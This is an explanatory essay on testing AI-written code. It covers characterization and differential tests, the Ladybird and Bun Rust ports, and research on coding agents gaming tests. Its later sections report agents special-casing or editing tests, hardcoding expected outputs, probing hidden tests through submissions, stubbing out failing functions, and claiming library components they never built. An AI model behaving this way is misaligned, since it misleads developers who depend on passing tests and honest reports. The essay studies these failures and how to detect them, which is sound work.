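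### When the old program is wrong

The main objection to characterization tests is that they preserve the old code's bugs, as does any expected result taken from that code. If the shop's old function had wrongly used `total > 50`, the recorded fee for a non-member who spends exactly 50 would be 5. When somebody later corrects the function, that test fails and the correction looks like a regression. An AI agent told to keep all the tests passing might put the bug back.

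Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 pull requests from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and planted small faults in or near the changed code, using only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. They then gave a language model the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, and had it write tests for the changed lines. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they enforced the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by doing the reverse. Most of the others gave the same result on the faulty and correct code.

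Between 83% and 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still enforced it after several later pull requests. When the researchers combined many faults in one codebase, the projects' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of them.

These percentages apply to code known to contain a fault, so the share in ordinary code should be much lower. Oueslati and colleagues reviewed EvoSuite's tests for an average of 374 classes in each of eight projects and judged only 1.2% of the tests to be wrong but passing. However, reviewers can miss subtle errors, and these were long-established projects.

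For a refactoring, preserving a bug is arguably correct. Feathers defines correct behaviour at this stage as whatever the code did yesterday, and treats wrong results as a separate issue. As a practical reason, he recalls in *Characterization Testing* that users complained when he fixed a bug early in his career, because they had come to depend on it. Keeping the refactoring and the fix separate also makes failures easier to interpret, since any change in behaviour during the refactoring is then a mistake.

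This reply works only if somebody eventually notices the bug and deals with it, so a person should review any recorded result that looks surprising. Feathers gives the example of a function that strips HTML-like tags from text and turns `<>` into nothing. A developer can't tell from the code alone whether that is a bug, and has to investigate or ask users. The EvoSuite-style test above also records a surprising result, a fee of 5 for an order total of −8, and somebody should ask whether the shop can have such an order.

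Reviewing all 202 values in the shop's snapshot would be tedious, and a tired reviewer could easily miss the wrong fee at 50. Tests based on the requirement can narrow the search. If the old function uses `total > 50`, a property-based test that checks whether non-members get free shipping on totals of 50 or more fails and identifies 50 as the failing value.

The fourth step of the procedure needs an exception for this case. A tool that discards every test that fails on the old code also discards the evidence of the bug. Charoosaei and colleagues could count tests that revealed a fault only because, unlike existing tools, they did not discard failing tests. Haroon and colleagues found many more such tests when they changed one line of a program so that it behaved differently. Of the 23,977 new tests that failed on the changed programs, 99% passed on the originals. If the change had been a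 bug, those tests would have exposed it. However, the programs came from a public collection of solutions to programming problems, so the models may have remembered what the programs should do, which no model could do for one shop's shipping rules.

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an AI agent that derives properties from Python code, tests them with Hypothesis, and investigates each failure. If the test was wrong, the agent corrects it. If the agent concludes that the code is wrong, it writes a bug report with a short script that reproduces the problem.

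Labels can keep recorded results from passing for requirements. If the old function uses `total > 50`, the shop's tests might look like this:

```
@pytest.mark.current     # recorded from the old function
def test_nonmember_at_50():
    assert fee(False, 50) == 5

@pytest.mark.required    # "orders of 50 or more ship free"
def test_nonmember_at_60():
    assert fee(False, 60) == 0
```

Both tests must pass throughout the refactoring. Afterwards, how to respond to a failure depends on the test's label. If a "required" test fails, the code is wrong unless the requirement has changed. If a "current" test fails, somebody has to compare the recorded value with the requirement, and may find that the new code is right. The developer who fixes the threshold would replace the first test with a "required" one that expects 0.

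The workflow in *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) also uses characterization tests first to document what the old code does, and later turns them into constraints that future changes must satisfy. A team could review surprising values and assign the labels at that later step, before an agent starts work on the code.

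## Using the old program as the reference for the new one

Characterization tests record the old program's output for inputs chosen in advance. Differential testing runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results, so it can cover many more inputs. Dristi and Dwyer used it to find the faulty refactorings that had passed their benchmarks' tests.

### The procedure

1. Describe the valid inputs.
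2. Generate many of them.
3. Run both versions on each input, from the same starting state.
4. Normalise the results, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as the time at the top of a report.
5. Compare what is left.
6. Shrink any input that gives a mismatch, by removing parts of it for as long as the results still differ.

Suppose the shop's program takes a batch of orders and prints a report with the fee for each one. In this code, `old` runs the program with the original shipping function and `new` runs it with the AI agent's rewrite, which has `total > 50`:

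```
def differ(orders):
    return normalise(old(orders)) != normalise(new(orders))

def shrink(orders):
    i = 0
    while i < len(orders):
        shorter = orders[:i] + orders[i+1:]
        if differ(shorter):
            orders = shorter   # the mismatch remains without this order
        else:
            i += 1             # the mismatch needs this order
    return orders

def find_difference():
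    for _ in range(1000):
        orders = [(random.choice([True, False]), random.randint(0, 1000))
                  for _ in range(20)]
        if differ(orders):
            return shrink(orders)
```

Each random order has a 1 in 2,002 chance of being a non-member's order of exactly 50, so about one batch in a hundred exposes the fault. The chance that all 1,000 batches miss it is about 1 in 20,000, so the test is very likely to find the fault without anyone having to calculate a fee or think of trying the boundary. Shrinking then reduces the failing batch of 20 orders to `[(False, 50)]`, for which the old fee is 0 and the new fee is 5.

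The mismatch shows only that the versions disagree. Somebody still has to look at the requirement to decide which one is right.

### Where the comparison fails

The search above works because there are few possible orders. If totals include cents, there are 100,001 possible totals from 0.00 to 1,000.00, and the same 20,000 random orders have only about a 10% chance of including a non-member's total of 50.00. The generator can improve the odds by using numbers that appear in the code, and their neighbours, but this does little to find faults that need an unusual combination of inputs or a very large input.

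The comparison also depends on the description of valid inputs. If the description allows an order total of −8, the team may spend time on differences that no customer could encounter. If it leaves out discounts, the comparison can't reveal faults in how the new program handles them.

Some programs can give different results on the same input even when nothing is wrong. If a shop's program gives random discounts, two correct versions can charge different amounts for the same order. Starting both with the same random seed solves this only if they draw the same random numbers in the same order. A fee that depends on the date can also differ if one version runs just before midnight and the other just after, so both need the same artificial clock. External services are harder to handle, because running both versions of a payment program would charge the customer twice. A team might record the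 payment service's replies and replay them, but there is no recorded reply if the new version sends a different request.

Intended changes also produce mismatches. If the shop lowers its threshold to 40, every non-member's order from 40 up to 50 should now differ, and the comparison needs a rule that treats these differences as correct. A rule that is too broad, such as ignoring all differences in orders below 50, would hide real faults. Normalising carries the same risk. Sorting every list before comparing would have hidden the jsoup fault, in which the right elements came back in the wrong order.

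Finally, like characterization tests, differential testing can't find a bug that both versions share. Careful ports are especially likely to copy bugs because they are meant to reproduce the old program's behavior.

### Equivalence proofs

An equivalence proof covers every valid input instead of a sample. For a set $V$ of valid inputs, it establishes that

$$\forall x \in V:\ \text{old}(x) = \text{new}(x).$$

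One common method translates both functions into logical formulas and has a solver search for an input on which they differ. For the shipping function, the solver looks for a membership status $m$ and a total $t$ such that

$$(m \lor t \ge 50) \neq (m \lor t > 50).$$

The only solution is a non-member with $t = 50$. The solver finds it just as easily when totals are in cents, because it works on the comparison itself instead of trying totals one by one. If the rewrite were correct, there would be no solution, which would prove that the old and new programs agree on every order.

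As with equivalent mutants, no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Proofs about loops often need a fact that stays true on each pass, which a person or a tool has to find. Some tools avoid this by checking only a fixed number of passes, so the proof covers only those. Proving a port equivalent also requires an exact model of both languages, including details such as when Rust drops the argument of a `debug_assert!`. Files, networks and parallel threads need models too, and a proof based on a wrong model may be worthless. Proofs are therefore much more practical for small, self-contained functions than for an entire browser or JavaScript runtime, and even a perfect proof leaves in place any bugs the two programs share.

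### Ladybird: identical output

*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes a two-week project to port the JavaScript compiler front end of Ladybird, a web browser under development, from C++ to Rust. The front end builds a syntax tree from JavaScript source and turns the tree into bytecode, the instructions that the rest of the engine executes. The new version had to reproduce the old output byte for byte. Kling, Ladybird's founder, decided what to port and in what order, and steered the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts. Several AI models then reviewed the code for mistakes.

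A compiler front end is close to ideal for differential testing. It turns text into a data structure without needing a clock, random numbers or a network, so its output needs almost no normalising. Kling required both the syntax tree and the bytecode to match, which can expose a mistake even when it has no visible effect on the running page.

The Rust version caused no regressions in 52,898 tests from test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep and checked that they produced identical output for all the JavaScript they received. Real websites contain odd code that a test author might never think of, though this check covers only the sites Kling visited.

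Identical output is a stricter requirement than correct output. A compiler can often assign values to registers (its numbered storage slots) in several equally good ways, but any choice other than the C++ version's would have failed the comparison. The Rust code therefore follows the C++ code closely, and Kling concedes that a Rust programmer wouldn't normally write it that way. Kling plans to simplify it once the team is comfortable retiring the C++ version. There is a good case for keeping the C++ version until the simplification is finished, because that too will be a refactoring.

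### Bun: an existing suite and separate reviewers

Ladybird's port covered one component, while Bun's replaced most of the program. Anthropic, which makes the model that did the port, acquired Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on Bun. The main account of the port therefore comes from an employee of the company that sells the model, for which a success is good advertising. Sumner discloses the acquisition and the use of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

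Sumner wanted a mechanical translation, with Rust code that closely resembled the Zig code. Before the translation started, Claude wrote a guide to translating common patterns and a table of how long each piece of memory had to stay available. After a trial on 3 of the 1,448 Zig files, up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once.

The existing test suite was usable because it was written in TypeScript, which Bun itself runs. The tests check Bun's behaviour from outside, so the same files could test both the Zig and Rust versions. If the tests had been written in Zig and called Bun's internal functions, the agents would have had to translate them too, and the same misreading could have ended up in both the code and its test. Willison calls the language of the tests a crucial factor because it let the suite act as a conformance suite for any new implementation.

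In the two days after the suite first ran on the project's build servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Some tests failed because the Rust version had improved on the original. One test passed only if Bun reported an error when parsing a configuration file with tables nested 25,000 deep, but the Rust parser used less stack memory and read the file.

In Bun's port, one instance of Claude wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for bugs, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate contexts without the writer's reasoning, and received only the diff, the list of changed lines, and an instruction to assume that the code was wrong. In the trial run, they also compared each Rust file with the Zig original. Sumner argues that a writer, human or AI, is biased towards getting its own code accepted. The port had no control group, so it can't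 show what the separate contexts added.

The reviewers caught serious bugs in code that compiled. In one case, the new code called libuv, an input/output library, to close a pipe to another program. Libuv closes the pipe a moment later and then frees its memory. But Rust had already freed that memory automatically at the end of the block, so libuv would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The compiler couldn't detect this because it doesn't check what the C library does with the pointer. The fix stops Rust from freeing the memory.

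When Sumner told the agents to make everything compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and began writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

### What failed afterwards

heise's *AI Porting* reports that on 5 May Sumner said there was a very high chance that all the code would be thrown out. Nine days later, the port was in Bun's main branch. Sumner had checked that the tests were really running and had read a lot of the code next to the Zig original, but no person had read all of it.

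Running the old and new versions side by side might have caught some of the 19 known regressions that followed:

- **Odd byte counts.** When Bun converted certain text to a string, the Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end, but the Rust code crashed. A generator that made files of random length in this encoding would have found the difference quickly.
- **An extra letter.** In an interactive update menu, the package name `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`. Comparing the menus character by character would have shown this, as long as the test terminal supported links.
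- **Too many filenames.** The port left a temporary value in place of a storage size, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed, but a random generator would be unlikely to create a project that large.

The filename fault also exposed an older bug. The agents had copied an off-by-one list index from the Zig code, and the smaller storage size made it possible to reach that position. Comparing the versions on ordinary projects would have shown no difference. Comparing debug builds would not have revealed the missing `debug_assert!` step either, because those builds worked correctly, so a comparison has to use the build that customers will receive.

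Memory safety, the main reason for choosing Rust, is harder to test. Rust guarantees that code outside blocks marked `unsafe` can't corrupt memory, as long as the code inside them is sound. Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) described a report on GitHub that one of Bun's functions broke this guarantee. Safe code could call it and end up with a reference to memory that no longer held the right data. The proposed fix marked the function as `unsafe`.

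A passing test suite can't rule out this kind of fault, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible caller. Even Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and looks for such errors, covers only the executions it observes, according to the Rust project's documentation. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), itself AI-generated, counted 13,365 uses of `unsafe` a week after the merge. That is about twice as many per line as in Deno, a competing runtime also written in Rust, based on the figures in *slopcoding at 90k github stars*. Sumner replies that 78% of the unsafe blocks are a single line, typically a call into a C library or a pointer from C++, and expects their number to fall.

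The port has worked well in use. Claude Code has run on it since June, and according to Sumner, hardly anyone noticed the switch. Prisma, a database company, ran the same script on both versions to check for a memory leak, a differential test in which it wanted the results to differ. The old version passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the new one stayed near 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds.

Bun 1.4, the first stable release of the Rust version, came out on 20 August. On 4 September, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed fixes for 15 faults that it labels as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a timeout of four seconds or less ended too early, and deleting a folder and its contents could raise an error. The notes don't attribute these faults to the port, and the many new features listed in *Bun 1.4* (2026) could have caused them instead. The count of regressions from the port therefore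 stays at 19 or rises to as many as 34, depending on how many of the 15 came from the port and were not already counted.

### Were the tests enough?

Sumner left Zig because of a steady stream of bugs that Bun's test suite had missed. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the same suite should be good enough to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley created Zig, so he isn't a neutral party either.

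Kelley is right that the suite couldn't establish that the new code was correct, as the 19 regressions show. But a port can be worthwhile without being correct in every respect, as long as it is better overall than the program it replaces. Many of the old bugs were memory errors, which the Rust compiler rejects in safe code or prevents by cleaning up automatically, so Sumner wasn't relying on the tests to find those. The tests had to catch translation mistakes, and they caught most of the known ones. Calling the code "unreviewed" is too strong, since AI reviewers checked every line, although it's fair if only a complete human review counts.

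Sumner and Kelley also disagree about whether the team was already fuzzing Bun, which means feeding it random programs to provoke crashes. Sumner writes that the team was doing this around the clock, while Kelley recalls the team telling Zig's developers in calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Since the merge, the team has added fuzzing of all Bun's parsers, and 100 billion runs have led to about 15 proposed fixes.

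Other commentators take positions in between. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as careful engineering, citing the trial run, the reviewers and the staged tests. Liu (2026) expects few problems in the short term because the tests cover the main paths and early users will find the obvious faults. In the long term, however, Liu sees structural risks. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, thinks other teams could repeat the process if they have an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the code very well.

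Ladybird's zero regressions and Bun's 19 are counts too small to show that identical output is the better standard. Bun had about one known regression per 28,000 lines of Zig. At that rate, a port of Ladybird's size, about 25,000 lines, would have had none about 40% of the time. Kling also reported Ladybird's result when the port was new, whereas Sumner counted Bun's regressions after almost two months of use. The better argument for Ladybird's method is that it can check any JavaScript, including code that no test author anticipated.

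The tests for both Ladybird and Bun existed before the ports, so the agents that wrote the new code didn't choose the standard for judging it. Misreading the old code didn't change the expected results either. But Bun's agents could still see the tests, and they worked from the error messages of each failing test.

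## What happens when tests become the target

Bun's agents worked from the list of failing tests until none were left, as coding agents commonly do. An agent that works this way stops at the first program that passes the tests, whether or not the program is correct.

Suppose each attempt at a task has a 10% chance of producing a correct program and a 1% chance of producing a wrong program that passes the tests. All other attempts fail. An agent that retries until a program passes will submit a wrong one about one time in eleven. On a harder task, the chance of a correct program might fall to 0.1% while the chance of a wrong program that passes stays at 1%. With up to 300 attempts, the agent will get a program past the tests 96% of the time, and ten out of eleven of those programs will be wrong. Using the same tests on this harder task, the chance of accepting a wrong program is 1% with a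 single attempt and 88% with up to 300.

Real agents search faster than this because they read the error messages and edit the code until the errors stop. If the suite has a gap, an agent that makes enough of these edits will probably find it, even without intending to cheat.

### Tests as a training reward

Reinforcement learning puts the same pressure on the model itself. The model attempts many programming tasks, software runs the tests on each attempt, and a pass earns a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the rewarded attempts, whether that was a real solution or a shortcut that passed the tests. When a model scores well on a measure in a way its designers didn't intend, researchers call it reward hacking.

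*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining data. The models worked on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs, with checks that they could skip, evade or alter. R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, took shortcuts 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for V3, which was trained mainly on example answers. The models' training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

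Reinforcement learning doesn't make shortcuts inevitable either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, whose training includes some reinforcement learning, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. On harder versions with the same shortcuts available, the shortcut rate rose for all 13 models, including from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3. This fits the arithmetic above, in which correct solutions become rarer on harder tasks while shortcuts stay just as easy.

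Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on what o3 does when a person's instructions conflict with what the grading software rewards. As a single training run progressed, the model increasingly did what the grader rewarded instead of what the person asked.

### Measuring the gap

One way to measure the effect is to divide the tests in two. The code writer can read or run the visible tests while working, but never sees the held-out tests, which check the same specification. If $s_{\text{visible}}$ and $s_{\text{held-out}}$ are the shares of each that a program passes, the gap is

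$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

The faulty shipping function with `total > 50` passes both of the shop's original tests. Suppose the shop holds out three more tests, for non-members with totals of 50 and 49 and a member with a total of 20. The function fails only the test with a total of 50, so an accidental bug produces a gap of 100% − 67%, or 33 percentage points, without any attempt to game the tests.

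*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser with a 1,500-line reference solution to an operating system kernel with a 110,000-line one. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test might need all three in one query. The specification already calls for these combinations, and the reference solutions pass both sets of tests.

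Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their held-out scores varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

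Part of this trend may come from the long tasks having fewer visible tests per line of code. The short tasks have 53 visible tests on average and the long ones have 54, although the long reference solutions are nine times the size. That is roughly one test per 100 lines for the short tasks and one per 840 lines for the long ones. A fairer experiment on whether long tasks encourage gaming would increase the number of visible tests along with the size of the program.

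### Gaming or inability?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but much of it may be due to inability. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, even though their scores on the visible tests were almost the same. A weaker model might take more shortcuts because it can't solve the task, or it might write worse code whose faults the visible tests don't catch.

The faults found in the programs support the second explanation. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join, because the agent had written each feature separately.

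Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could do that work once the visible tests covered it. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. If agents still fail at combinations after seeing tests for them, lack of skill is the more likely reason.

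The database gives users wrong answers whether the model was unable to write correct code or gamed the tests, but the remedy depends on the cause. A stronger model or better visible tests can help if the model lacked the ability, while addressing gaming requires protected tests and a search for shortcuts.

The clearest exploit came from the C compiler task. The search software around the agent kept several candidate programs and favored those with the best scores on the visible tests. One candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The agent later wrote a candidate that stored the expected outputs for the visible test programs and compiled nothing. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Because the selection rule used only visible test results, the software chose this candidate and discarded the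 real compiler.

In an earlier version of the study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips. A visible benchmark timed each piece alone, and a hidden one timed the training of a full model that used it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Some of this gap arises without any gaming of the benchmark, since speeding up one part of a program may do little for the whole.

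A gap between visible and held-out scores can arise even when developers have no access to the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under human supervision that passed every test in a different suite, of more than 900 C programs, used during development. On *SpecBench*, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. Nearly all of the roughly 50 held-out failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The development suite tested only valid programs.

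### The right behaviour in the wrong place

A coding agent can also pass held-out behavioural tests without delivering what it was asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, a working data table for web pages, written in the React framework. They asked it to rebuild the table as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The 222 tests operated the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column heading and checking the order of the rows.

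There were 18 runs, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5, under three conditions. In two of the conditions, the agent could run the tests any number of times. It saw each test's name and result but not the test code.

| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed (of 222) | Runs with part of the library unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Yes, described as an aid and not the goal | 6 | 161–222 | 2 |
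| Yes, without that warning | 6 | 221–222 | 5 |

The run that scored 161 had access but never ran the tests. The other 11 runs with access all scored 221 or 222.

A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests need a demo page that uses it. In seven runs, the agent put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo. The tests passed, but a developer who installed the library would have received unused, untested code or nothing at all. In one run with GPT-5.5, the agent produced only a single 1,758-line file with no library, although its final message listed reusable components.

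Ma and colleagues found this by auditing four functions: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each one, they checked whether the library contained code for it and whether the demo called that code. Across the 12 runs with access, the code was missing in 8 of 48 cases and present but unused in another 12.

They then checked the audit by ablation, replacing the library's code for a function with code that does nothing and rerunning the relevant tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the demo wasn't using the library's resizing code. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same edit reduced the passes from 29 to 17. All the relevant tests still passed when they disabled each of the 12 unused pieces, and some failed when they disabled each of three pieces that the audit had judged to be in use.

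The disabled code is in effect a very large mutant. It survives because the tests check the table's behaviour thoroughly but don't check which code produces it. A structural test, like those RefactorForge uses for renamed functions, could check that the demo uses the library's sorting.

The experiment has one task and two models, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Running the tests also required a demo, which gave the agents with access to them a second place to put the behaviour. None of the agents without access submitted a demo. Their libraries were real but lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours, so access to the tests helped agents get the behaviour right.

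### Tests that a correct program fails

It is often hard to prove that an agent took a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the doubt by making tests contradict the specification. In the shop example, such a test would expect a non-member with a total of 50 to pay 5 for shipping, while the requirement says the order ships free. A second version of each task keeps the correct test and adds the contradictory one, so no ordinary function can pass both.

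The agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A correct program would fail the tests, so any pass meant the agent had taken a shortcut. Some agents changed the tests, some recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer, and others interfered with how the test compared results.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered expected value and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with an altered value.

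These rates come from tasks where agents can't succeed honestly, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. Some of the shortcuts also look less serious than others. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) argue in *EvilGenie* that a developer may want an agent to correct a wrong test, although the agents in *ImpossibleBench* had been told not to.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the LiveCodeBench tasks to current Claude models in November 2026. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). In every pass, the code made an exception for the altered test. No model passed a task with contradictory tests, which a single exception can't satisfy.

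Other figures from 2026 are higher, but they measure different things. Rogero reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try shortcuts in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. In June, the software company Cursor used an AI model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Looking up solutions inflates a benchmark score, but a developer's new problem has no published solution for the agent to find.

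It isn't clear whether stronger models take more shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* found that they generally do, except for Claude models, while *SpecBench* found smaller gaps for stronger models. In Ghosh's results, the middle of the three models took by far the most shortcuts. Model strength is therefore a poor guide to how closely a team needs to check.

### Detecting shortcuts on ordinary problems

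*EvilGenie* is closer to normal work because most of its problems can be solved without cheating. It consists of 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, and agents can read and edit the tests. Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They compared three ways of detecting shortcuts: held-out tests, a check for edited test files, and AI judges that read the final code. People reviewed the solutions that any method flagged.

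On the 145 problems with clear requirements, clear-cut shortcuts were rare, at 0.7% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, 2.1% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and 0.7% for Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, the rates were 44%, 33% and 22%, respectively. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the increase suggests that flawed tests lead to shortcuts.

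The held-out tests did not reliably distinguish honest solutions from shortcuts and rules of thumb. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were shortcuts, three were rules of thumb that didn't solve the whole problem, and four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other rules of thumb, all from Claude Code, passed all the visible and held-out tests.

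This is partly because Gabor and colleagues drew the held-out tests at random from the same set as the visible ones, so both groups missed much the same faults. A random split can catch a program that memorised particular answers, but it is unlikely to expose a faulty method that works across the whole set. *SpecBench* found large gaps because its held-out tests check something that the visible ones don't.

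GPT-5 did better as a judge. On the problems with clear requirements, it wrongly flagged one solution and caught every shortcut the reviewers knew about. However, the reviewers read only a few of the solutions that no method had flagged, so every method may have missed some shortcuts. The judges were also compared on only 12 confirmed cases.

### How well the remedies work

**Protecting the tests.** An agent can't pass by editing the tests if they are read-only or if the team restores the originals before the final run. This protection worked well in *ImpossibleBench* for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests. It doesn't stop an agent from writing code that makes an exception for a particular test. Ghosh allowed Sonnet 5.5 to edit the tests, but none of the model's 39 passes left an edited test in place, so read-only files wouldn't have prevented any of them.

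Edit detection has the same limit, and its results need some interpretation. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini deleted the test script six times, but only after writing a correct solution, apparently to tidy up.

Broader protection can prevent more shortcuts. Thaman made the checking files inaccessible, enforced each required step and tightened the rules for valid output. Shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These measures are practical to use on every task, though they may work less well as models find subtler shortcuts.

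When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests completely, passes on impossible tasks fell almost to zero. Performance on the ordinary tasks also fell, probably because some SWE-bench tests require details that the task description leaves out. A team can avoid most of that loss by giving the agent visible tests to work with and using separate held-out tests for acceptance. Held-out tests can still accept wrong code even when the agent isn't gaming them, as SWE-bench's did.

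To stay hidden, tests also have to run somewhere that the agent's code can't read from or send messages to. Rogero describes how GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

In Ghosh's experiment, an AI judge caught all 55 shortcuts, while fixed rules caught 27. The judge also wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. The judges in *ImpossibleBench* caught 86% to 89% of shortcuts on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where changes span several files. One judge accepted an agent's explanation that its code preserved compatibility with older software, even though the task was to stop relying on the old behaviour.

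If shortcuts are rare, most of a judge's alarms can be false. Gabor and colleagues cite figures from METR, whose judge missed 16.7% of shortcuts and flagged 4.6% of runs without shortcuts. METR found shortcuts in 2.3% of GPT-5's runs. At those rates, only about three in ten alarms would point to a real shortcut. Such a judge is useful for choosing which changes a person should read, but it shouldn't reject changes by itself.

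A stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's pass rate on contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, but o3 still passed 33%. On SWE-bench, GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%. Ghosh tested two one-sentence additions to Sonnet 5.5's instructions on 60 impossible tasks. The model passed 22 with neither addition, 8 when told that an AI reviewer would check the session for cheating, and 1 when told not to write special cases for tests. Neither sentence measurably reduced its success on ordinary tasks.

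Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always help. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero cites, a model took shortcuts in 80% of runs, and adding "Please do not cheat" did not change the rate. Such an instruction is easy to add, but a team should still check whether the agent follows it.

Agents may also take fewer shortcuts if they have another way to finish. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's pass rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. When an agent asks for help, the team also learns that one of its tests may be wrong.

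### How held-out tests wear out

Held-out tests lose their value as their results reach the code writer. Suppose the shop holds out 20 orders, and the agent knows the orders but not the expected fees, each of which is either 0 or 5. If the shop reports which orders failed, one submission reveals all the expected fees, because any wrong fee must be the other value. If it reports only the number of failures, the agent can change one fee at a time and watch the count, which takes at most 20 more submissions. In both cases, the agent can then pass all 20 tests without writing a correct function.

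Agents usually know less than this about the tests, but they get many chances to learn. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, each test's name described the behaviour it checked, and Claude executed the suite between 35 and 114 times in each run where it had access to it. Claude never saw the tests' code, but it used the results to guide its work just as it would have used visible tests, so a score of 222 was weak evidence about behaviour that the tests didn't cover.

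Held-out tests can become less reliable with repeated use even if the agent never learns the results, because a team that picks the highest-scoring of many programs is partly picking the luckiest, as in the earlier example of a thousand programs. If 20 programs with independent faults would each pass 80% of all possible tests, the highest score among them on 100 random held-out tests will typically be about 87%.

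People can also pass on test results. If a held-out test fails and a developer tells the agent that members still pay for shipping on small orders, the agent can use that information to fix the fault. But it could also fix only that case, so the test no longer provides independent evidence. The team should move it to the visible tests and write a new held-out test to replace it.

A team can keep held-out tests useful for longer by running them only when the agent has finished, and by reporting a single pass or fail, or one counterexample, without revealing the tests. Used tests are easy to replace for a refactoring or a port, where the old program supplies the expected results, but replacing them takes more work for a new feature, where somebody has to work out each expected result.

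## When one model writes both the code and its tests

When an AI model adds a feature, it often also works out the expected results for the tests. If it misinterprets the request, the code and the tests can be wrong in the same way, even without any attempt to game the tests.

Suppose the shop asks a model to write the shipping function from scratch, with tests. The model takes "50 or more" to mean "more than 50" and writes:

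```
def fee(member, total):
    if member or total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5

def test_nonmember_at_50():
    assert fee(False, 50) == 5
```

The test uses the best possible input, the exact boundary, but expects the wrong fee, so the faulty function passes and a correct one would fail.

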